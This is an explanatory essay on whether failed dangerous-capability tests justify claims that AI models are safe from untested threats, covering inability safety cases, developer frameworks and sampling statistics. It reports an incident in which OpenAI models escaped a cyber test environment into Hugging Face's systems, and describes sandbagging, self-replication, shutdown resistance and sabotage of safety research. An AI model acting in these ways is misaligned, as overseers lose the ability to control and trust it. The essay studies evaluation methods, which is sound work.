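# What failed tests in some hazard domains show about AI threats nobody tested

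## What is the argument from tested to untested threats?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a few dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, cyberattack and autonomous action. A poor score counts in favour of releasing a model, or of releasing it with lighter safeguards. Users can then attempt harms that no test covered. The argument from tested to untested threats is that a model too weak to cause the harms its developer tested for is also too weak to cause the untested ones.

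A *hazard domain* is a broad area of possible harm, such as biology or cyberattack. Each domain contains many *threat routes*, which are specific ways an AI system could cause or enable severe harm. A *threat model* is a written account of who acts along one route, what steps they take, how the AI helps, and what happens as a result. Evaluators cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for steps of the route. Such a test is called a *dangerous capability evaluation*. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator treats the threat as real and requires safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Every policy METR examined for its original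 2024 study used capability thresholds.

### One model and its tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the trained network, run it privately and retrain it. OpenAI could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or take them back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested the model before release in three categories: biological and chemical threats, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement.

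One of the cyber tests was a cyber range, an emulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI used five scenarios and ran 30 trials of each evaluation. In one scenario, set at an online retailer, the model had to break into a web shop by inserting commands into its database queries, reuse login credentials and move on through the network. In one configuration the model received only a goal and an access key; in another it also received a rough plan of attack; in a third it received part of the code for a solution. No model in the comparison, including gpt-oss-120b, solved any scenario unaided or with the plan.

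An attacker could retrain an open-weight model before using it, so OpenAI tested that too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both domains. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

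A model fails here if it falls short of a threshold, which can happen even if it scores well on some of the tests. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, all the models that OpenAI compared beat 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. On a harder test of finding and explaining errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, they all scored below the equivalent human score of 36.4%.

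OpenAI had evidence about three categories, and adversarially trained versions of the model for only two of them. But the release made the model available for any use.

### How a failed test becomes a safety claim

Developers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in the particular setting where people will use it. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

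In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort such arguments for AI into four categories, which they illustrate with a diamond and a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber is committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or because a reliable security manager vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument is a claim that the AI system is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. This category matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot control the copies after release. Clymer and colleagues think that inability arguments can be strong for weak systems but will stop working as systems become more capable, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have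 some of the dangerous abilities in question.

The most detailed example is in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, where Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattack. They start from the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind and work down to individual test scores. They divide the claim by hazard domain and pursue only the cyber branch. Within it, they separate conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody has yet seen.

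For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat models, each with an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The threat is real if the system lifts the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

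The developer then turns the threat model into proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges, exercises where the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark has to correspond to the skill of real people, so evaluators should first learn how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search.

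The evaluation settings come next. The model can work alone under automatic scoring, with a person who gives it hints, or as an assistant to human volunteers in a controlled trial. Different settings can expose different dangers, because an attacker with some technical skill might build an autonomous agent that does better than the attacker could by typing questions into a chatbot. The results are at the bottom of the structure, along with evidence of adequate *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that bring out a model's full ability.

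Each step down needs a further claim to hold it in place. Goemans and colleagues call these side-claims, and propose ways to support them.

| Step | What must also be true | Proposed support |
|---|---|---|
| Divide overall risk into hazard domains | The list includes every major domain, and risks that are acceptable singly remain acceptable together | Outside assessments, including by governments; standard hazard analyses |
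| Divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel | The two kinds cover all attacks | None needed, since the kinds are opposites |
| List threat models for conventional attacks | The developer chose the right ones | Work by authoritative outside bodies, or an outside check on the developer's own |
| Turn a threat model into proxy tasks | Failure on the tasks implies that the threat is of no concern | Expert opinion; experiments with people of known skill |
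| Choose evaluation settings | The settings match the ways an attacker could use the system | Expert opinion |
| Run the tests | The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Elicitation records, independent review, results after fine-tuning |

If every row holds, the failed test supports a claim about a technical non-expert and critical infrastructure. A claim about conventional cyberattack in general requires the whole list of threat models and covers only the threats on that list. To extend the claim further, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system incapable of these is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere.

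Goemans and colleagues do not extend the argument to novel attacks. Nobody can list these in advance, so they propose that the developer watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. That last step was not available for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source system offline, so its safety case may need more foresight. They also leave open whether a developer can ever know that the list of threat models is complete, and call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

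### The argument in full

Goemans and colleagues do not infer from failed hacking tests that a model is harmless in general, and OpenAI drew no such conclusion about gpt-oss-120b. But anyone who releases a model mainly because it failed its tests relies on something close to that inference. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a British government body's short account of the cyber template, describes inability as the implicit argument whenever evaluators use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer cannot stop at reporting a score below the threshold, and also has to justify the threshold by explaining why systems below it are safe enough. Written out for all hazards at once, the argument runs as follows:

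1. The model failed the tests: it fell short of the capability threshold in every tested domain.
2. The failures reflect real inability.
3. Every untested route either resembles a tested one or needs an ability that the model lacks.
4. No untested route is easier than the tested ones.

Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm by any route.

The strongest models of late 2026 no longer fail all the tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument therefore applies to weaker models and to thresholds that models have not yet crossed.

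Premise 2 is about the quality of the testing. OpenAI said its own capture-the-flag results were probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. Premises 3 and 4 extend the argument to untested threats, and explaining why it needs both requires some notation.

Suppose a route r requires ability k at level d(r, k), and the model and its user together have that ability at level a(k). The route is open to them only if a(k) is at least d(r, k) for every ability that r requires. If a failure truly shows that a tested route t is closed, then a(k) is less than d(t, k) for at least one ability. That shortfall also closes an untested route u if u requires the ability at the same level or higher. Otherwise, u stays open unless another shortfall closes it.

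"Easier" in premise 4 therefore has to mean easier in the respect that stopped the model. A model might fail the online-retailer scenario because it loses track of a long chain of steps, yet still manage a route that needs only one ingenious step, even if experts rated that route as more difficult. The user also matters, because a person may supply the ability that the model lacks. OpenAI's trials with a rough plan partly tested this.

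Evidence could support premise 3 by showing that the tested domains are a fair sample of all hazards, that abilities in different domains rise together, or that many routes require the same ability, which the model lacks. Premise 4 needs evidence that evaluators already test the easiest routes.

Critics have already objected to a version of premise 3 in a published inability argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They concluded that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires the abilities it tested for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) expresses surprise at the same step in the argument, because safety engineers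 normally list the hazards and the pathways to them first, then make an argument about each one.

### A missing route and a missing domain

An untested route may lie inside a domain that evaluators did test. A developer might test whether a model can find weaknesses in power and water systems but never test spear phishing, in which an attacker uses personal details to trick someone into revealing sensitive information. The developer can at least compare routes within the same domain. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers on a single scale from the non-technical novice to the well-resourced nation state, and developers can use past attacks to judge which routes a novice could manage. The ranking can still be wrong, and governments may keep some attack methods secret from developers.

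It is harder to draw conclusions about a domain that nobody tested. The cyber template does not argue that the list of domains is complete, and Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on third parties for that claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports this kind of gap in practice. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, but omits harm from plain mistakes, from interactions among many AI agents, and from combinations of misuse and misalignment.

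Similarly, mass manipulation of public opinion falls under none of the three categories in which OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b. The "easiest threat model" has a fairly clear meaning within cyberattack, but ranking hackers doesn't show whether hacking is easier than manipulation. Until someone finds a common scale of difficulty, the phrase has no clear meaning across the two domains. The case would be weaker still if developers chose their domains for convenience.

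### Proof and probability

If the premises of the numbered argument are true, with "resembles" and "easier" read strictly in the senses given above, its conclusion must be true. But premises 3 and 4 cover every untested route, including routes that nobody has described, so a single exception to either makes it false. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams, the groups that play the attacker, cannot meet this standard: "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors." They ask instead that the red team be competitive with malicious users, and with the AI systems themselves, at finding harmful strategies. This replaces the claim that no route exists with the weaker claim that nobody is likely to find one while the system is deployed. Even the weaker claim is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because its deployment has no fixed end.

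Uncertainty also accumulates when every premise has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of the cyber inability argument that had seven independent components. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that developers could be that confident in judgments about an uncertain future. By the same arithmetic, the four premises above would each need about 98.7%.

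A failed test can still be useful evidence without proving anything. Its usefulness depends on how often models that could cause the untested harm would fail the test anyway. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model can cause severe harm by an untested route. Models without that ability fail the existing tests 95% of the time. If models with the ability would fail only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance from 10% to about 2.3%. If they would fail 80% of the time, because the route draws on different skills, the chance falls only to about 8.6%.

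In the second case, the evaluator ends up more than 91% confident that the model is incapable, but was already 90% confident before the test. Barrett and colleagues warn against attributing all of that confidence to the test, and recommend looking at how much the confidence changed as well as its final level.

How far a model falls short also matters. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because uncertainty about the tests and the threshold then matters more. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the tasks. gpt-oss-120b failed one such test, the cyber range with a rough plan supplied. That result indicates that the model is some way from being able to attack a network like the retailer's unaided, but it doesn't measure how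 far the model is from causing a harm that depends on other abilities.

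## Which threats are tested, and who chooses them?

The companies that build AI models mostly decide for themselves which threats to test. A company may leave out a domain because it thinks severe harm there is unlikely, or because nobody knows how to test for it. The omission offers some reassurance only if the company has good reason to think the harm is unlikely.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, sets out how the company picks the areas it calls Tracked Categories. OpenAI measures a model's ability in these areas before each major release and prepares safeguards in case the model crosses a threshold. An area qualifies if the risk meets five criteria:

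1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Evaluators can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible threat model in the area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor.
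5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Three areas met all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

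A threat must meet every criterion to be listed. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would not be severe by OpenAI's definition. A harm that built up slowly would not qualify if society had time to correct it. A familiar kind of attack still counts as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of less skilled people.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, so its framework no longer requires a test of persuasive ability before each release. The company said that the risks did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It still prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations.

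OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's, so overlap between two companies' lists is weaker evidence that each independently found the most important threats.

### Choices within a category

OpenAI does not test every threat within a tracked category either. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. If a model falls short in biology, OpenAI can treat it as falling short in chemistry too.

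A leading company regularly reasons in this way from a tested threat to a less tested one. The greater severity of biological threats is a good reason to test them first, but it does not show that a model too weak to help someone grow a pathogen is also too weak to help someone make a toxic chemical. The two tasks take different materials, equipment and knowledge.

OpenAI also decides how closely to examine each model. Every covered model first takes automated tests, with preset scores that indicate it may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can instead ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

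The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI's senior leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Outside experts may advise, but the company decides. Accounts differ on who now does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

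### Threats that nobody can yet measure

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, of areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The company works on threat models and tests for these areas, and may later move them to the tracked list.

| Research category | The ability in question | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
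| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than under real conditions | Use elicitation that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper bound on ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging the controls on the model | Require safeguards that hold up against this ability if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
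| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone to create a radiological threat, or to develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI used to track some of these areas. An earlier version of the framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split into three parts in April 2025. It tracked self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because their threat models were not yet mature enough. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats there in the same revision.

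Requiring a threat to be "measurable" can exclude even one as severe as a nuclear explosion. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study the nuclear threat outside a classified setting, because much of the information needed to build a working weapon is classified. It adds that a builder would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise in ballistics.

These explanations support different conclusions. The shortage of fissile material suggests that most users would fail however good the model was. Secrecy only explains why OpenAI cannot find out how much the model would help. Tests that leave out classified material could miss a future model's ability to give a state weapons programme substantial help with a classified design problem.

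OpenAI checks whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. Because this check measures a safeguard rather than what the model could do if the safeguard failed, it cannot support an inability argument.

OpenAI chooses which domains to track partly by how easily it can measure them, so the tested domains are not a random sample of all hazards. This criterion is still reasonable for a company that has to attach safeguards to a definite threshold, because a threshold that nobody can measure would either never take effect or take effect arbitrarily. But a domain's absence from the tracked list does not show that models are weak in it.

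### Changes since April 2025

By late 2026 OpenAI had announced a revision of the framework but was still using the same three tracked categories. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said the framework would have to change. The two main reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as deployment, and add no new hazard domain.

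OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three categories as before. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that both models in the release, Astra and the smaller Sol, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra also met the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument for these models at those thresholds, but it could still make one at the Critical thresholds for biology and self-improvement.

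The Hugging Face incident also shows a weakness in looking only where danger seems most likely. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was unmonitored. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring differs from capability testing, but a company that chooses its tests by expected danger can make the same mistake.

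### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, weighs threats against one another instead of applying a pass-or-fail list. In an appendix, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the criteria:

- The threat combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage.
- AI has a clear role in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
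- The scenario survives a comparison with history. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Other factors may count too, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would arrive with little warning.

The first criterion is similar to calculating expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally.

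Its treatment of sabotage gives an example. An AI system used inside a company might tamper with safety research and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose the catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, so its expected damage is *pD*. Sabotage that raised the probability by half would add 0.5*pD*, or about half the catastrophe's original expected damage, which is enough to make sabotage a priority.

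The historical comparison could work against unfamiliar threats. OpenAI's "net new" criterion requires that AI make possible something that existing tools do not, while Anthropic starts with some doubt about attacks with little precedent. Anthropic's exception for changed patterns reduces the conflict, but using it requires a specific reason to think that AI will make a difference, which nobody can have for a route they have not thought of.

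The February report covers four categories of threat. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known kinds made by people with limited resources and the other covering novel kinds made by better-resourced teams. The third is sabotage by AI systems, and the fourth is automated research that greatly speeds up progress in important fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for the same four threats.

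Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks will produce more robust safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that the results will often generalise in part. This is plausible for safeguards. Engineers can adapt a filter for dangerous biology questions to cover another subject, and for novel weapons the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it built for known weapons, across a wider range of uses. But a low test score does not generalise in the same way, because a model's failure to answer dangerous biology questions does not measure its ability in another subject.

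Ease of measurement affects Anthropic's choices too. Its threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and because the field is easier to assess. If models are strongest at AI research, their failure there is some evidence that they would also fail in the other three fields, but the ease of assessing AI research is not evidence about those fields.

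### The place of cyberattack

The February report did not include cyberattacks by malicious users among its four categories, although OpenAI treats them as one of its three. Outside that report, Anthropic's threat intelligence staff track how attackers use AI. Anthropic's sabotage category includes the possibility that an AI system would insert security flaws into important code, but it covers AI systems acting on their own, not an outside criminal who uses Claude to attack a power company.

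Anthropic's criteria might justify the omission. The company reserves "catastrophic" for extreme outcomes such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and past cyberattacks have not come close to that. But the criteria make an exception where AI is likely to depart from historical patterns, and there is a strong case for applying it to cyberattack after the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's Critical rating for its own models.

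The omission matters because Anthropic finds low risk from each of its four priority threats and then judges that its development and deployment of AI so far pass a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. Such a test should count every serious harm, including those outside the four categories. The judgment may be correct, but the four low ratings cannot establish it without some further reason to think that the other threats are small.

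### What European rules add

In the European Union, companies no longer decide entirely for themselves which threats to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four "systemic risks" for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

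Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. They list the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, then examine the nature and sources of those risks and decide which are systemic. Because the developer does this search itself, a threat that it fails to imagine can still go untested.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, covers the same four risks but sets a much lower threshold for severity. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attack that killed 500 people would count under this framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

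A risk can be on the legal list without having a test. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing before release. This is reasonable for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition that would be hard to reproduce in a short test. But monitoring does not work for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, which people can run privately.

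| Hazard domain | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked; biological tests have priority | Covered; biological tests have priority | Two of the four categories |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Covered; threat models still in development | Not a core category |
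| Cyberattack | Tracked | Covered | Not a core category |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, as self-improvement | Covered under loss of control | Core category |
| Harmful action by the AI itself | Several research categories | Covered under loss of control; most risk levels exploratory | Core category, as sabotage |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered; approach exploratory | Not a core category |

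OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule that out. This precaution depends on having a threshold, so it does not extend to hazards for which OpenAI has defined none, such as manipulation.

### How much public benchmarks cover

Developers and outside researchers also compare models on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. These could in principle fill some of the gaps. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well widely used benchmarks match the capabilities and tendencies that European rules treat as sources of systemic risk. They used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capability or tendency each one tested.

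The questions were concentrated in a few areas. More than half of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to hallucinate, or state false information as fact. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, which are abilities central to loss of control.

The number of questions is only a rough measure of coverage, because one realistic simulation of a cyberattack can reveal more than thousands of multiple-choice questions. The study also looked at general benchmarks, but the largest developers run specialised tests for dangerous capabilities, including OpenAI's tests for self-improvement, so the gap is smaller for those companies than the counts suggest. A developer that relied only on the public benchmarks would have no evidence about those three abilities, even if its model scored badly on them.

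## Are the tested domains a fair sample of all hazards?

According to the sampling argument, if the tested domains are a random sample of everything that could go wrong, a model that fails in all of them probably fails in most of the others too. The argument's main appeal is that it requires no theory of how AI abilities relate to one another, just as a pollster can estimate the views of millions of people from a thousand interviews without knowing why they hold those views.

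The inference from tested to untested threats is strongest when evaluators have a complete list of threat routes, draw *n* of them at random, and test each one accurately. Let *p* be the proportion of listed routes that are open to the model.

### What a run of failures can show

Each random draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a route that is closed. If the draws are independent, the model fails every test with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* makes an unbroken run of failures unlikely, so evaluators can rule out any value of *p* that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

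*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Medical researchers use this formula when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that leaves up to 31% of patients with permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. But the rate could still be 28%, and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

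If a model has failed in four domains, and those domains are treated as random draws, the upper limit on the share of all routes open to it is 53% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 random draws, with the model failing in every one.

| Failed tests | Upper limit on *p* (95% confidence) | Laplace's estimate for the next route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
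| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If more than 53% of routes were open, four random tests would all end in failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that *p* is below 53% also depends on what the evaluator believed before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

Random sampling can show that few routes are open, but evaluators would have to test nearly all of them to show that none are. After 59 failures, the limit of 5% still allows 50 open routes on a list of 1,000. An inability argument holds only if none are open. If exactly one of the 1,000 were open, 59 tests would miss it 94% of the time, and evaluators would have to test 950 routes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

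Repeated attempts at one route do not enlarge the sample of routes. The 30 failures of gpt-oss-120b in the online-retailer scenario put an upper limit of about 9.5% on its success rate there, but they do not show how many other routes are open.

### Laplace's rule

The third column of the table uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. He treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any testing. After *n* failures, the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, and its mean is 1/(*n* + 2). Four failures give 1/6, or about 17%. This is far below 53% because it averages over all values of *p*, while 53% is the highest value that the tests have not ruled out.

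The 1/6 applies to one further route drawn at random, but an inability argument covers all the remaining routes. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a model that has failed on *n* routes would also fail on *m* more random routes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). With four failures and ten further routes, this is 5/15, so the probability that the model would succeed on at least one of the ten is 2/3.

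The estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure, so the first estimate is 50%. An evaluator who starts as if they had seen one success and nine failures would first estimate 10%, then 1/14, or about 7%, after four more failures.

Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1,826,200 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Evaluators also know more about hazards than a count of failures. They know, for example, that a nuclear weapon, unlike a phishing email, needs fissile material. Such knowledge should usually outweigh a calculation from four results.

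### Estimating what nobody has seen

Both formulas assume that the list of routes is complete. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and published in 1953, allows for an incomplete list.

Suppose an ecologist catches *n* insects, and *f*₁ species appear in the catch exactly once. The estimated probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is *f*₁/*n*. To see why, imagine removing one insect at random from the catch and treating it as the next one caught. It would look like a new species only if it was the sole member of its species in the catch, which has probability *f*₁/*n*.

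Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it millions of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to its species. Böhme fuzzed a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had generated 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

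None of the inputs crashed the program, so any later crash would count as something new. The estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. This is a sound inference from uneventful tests to undiscovered faults, and it is based on more than a hundred million draws.

Four hazard domains with one test each give a very different result. All four kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next hazard will be of a new kind is 4/4, or 1. This estimate shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because a sample without repeats contains no information about how much remains unseen.

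To use the method properly, evaluators would have to decide what counts as an insect and what counts as a species. A natural choice is to treat each concrete plan for causing severe harm as an insect and the threat route it follows as its species. For example, if an evaluator collected 200 plans from red-teamers working separately, sorted them by route, and found 12 routes that appeared only once, the chance that the next plan would follow a new route would be about 12/200, or 6%. That would be useful evidence on whether a developer's list of threat models is complete, a question Goemans and colleagues left open. The evaluator would still have to test whether the model could carry out any of the plans.

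The 6% would also apply only to plans that such red-teamers can think of. Böhme places the same restriction on fuzzing estimates, which hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. He compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the method to AI systems in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They consider faults such as an AI agent deleting an important database. A developer runs the agent on tasks drawn from its expected use, and after each task calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will produce a new kind of fault. The developer can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. Stopping this way would make an ordinary confidence limit unreliable, but this one allows for it.

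Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used AI coding agents, and sorted the faults into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of fault was below 10%. Those sessions all came from one kind of work, so the much broader range of possible hazards would probably require more sessions.

### Random draws from a known population

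Developers choose hazard domains partly by ease of measurement and expected damage, not at random. Choosing them this way can make the formula give wrong results, however many tests the evaluators run.

In a hypothetical list of 100 routes, 40 are easy to measure and 60 are not. The model can complete 15 of the 60 but none of the 40. Evaluators who test all 40 measurable routes see only failures, and the formula gives them an upper limit of 7%. The true figure is 15%, and further tests of the same 40 routes would lower the calculated limit, moving it further from the true figure.

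Statisticians can correct for uneven selection if they know each item's probability of selection. Li and colleagues weight each result by the task's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test, so a task that appears half as often in the test as in real use counts double. The correction requires an upper limit on that ratio, so every task users might bring must have some chance of selection. Weighting therefore can't correct for a domain that the developer excluded, because its tasks had no chance of being tested.

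A biased selection can also make failures more informative than they would be under random selection, if developers test the threats that their model is most likely to manage. But this requires separate evidence about which threats are easiest, because the sampling formula doesn't provide any.

Random selection also requires a population to select from. A pollster can use an electoral register, but no equivalent list exists for threat routes, and it is unclear what kind of item it should contain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, people who misuse AI, organisational failure, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. These may have different causes or need different safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking one pathway can reduce the risk from that pathway, but that analysts have to examine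 the alternatives before judging overall risk. A capability test measures what a model can do, so it could not sample the organisational failures on such a list.

The population of routes to harm also changes whenever models gain access to new tools or users discover new methods, whereas Böhme has to assume that the probability of meeting each species stays roughly constant during testing. Four failures recorded before a release are a sample of the routes that existed then, but people can go on using an open-weight model for years.

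### The problem of counting routes

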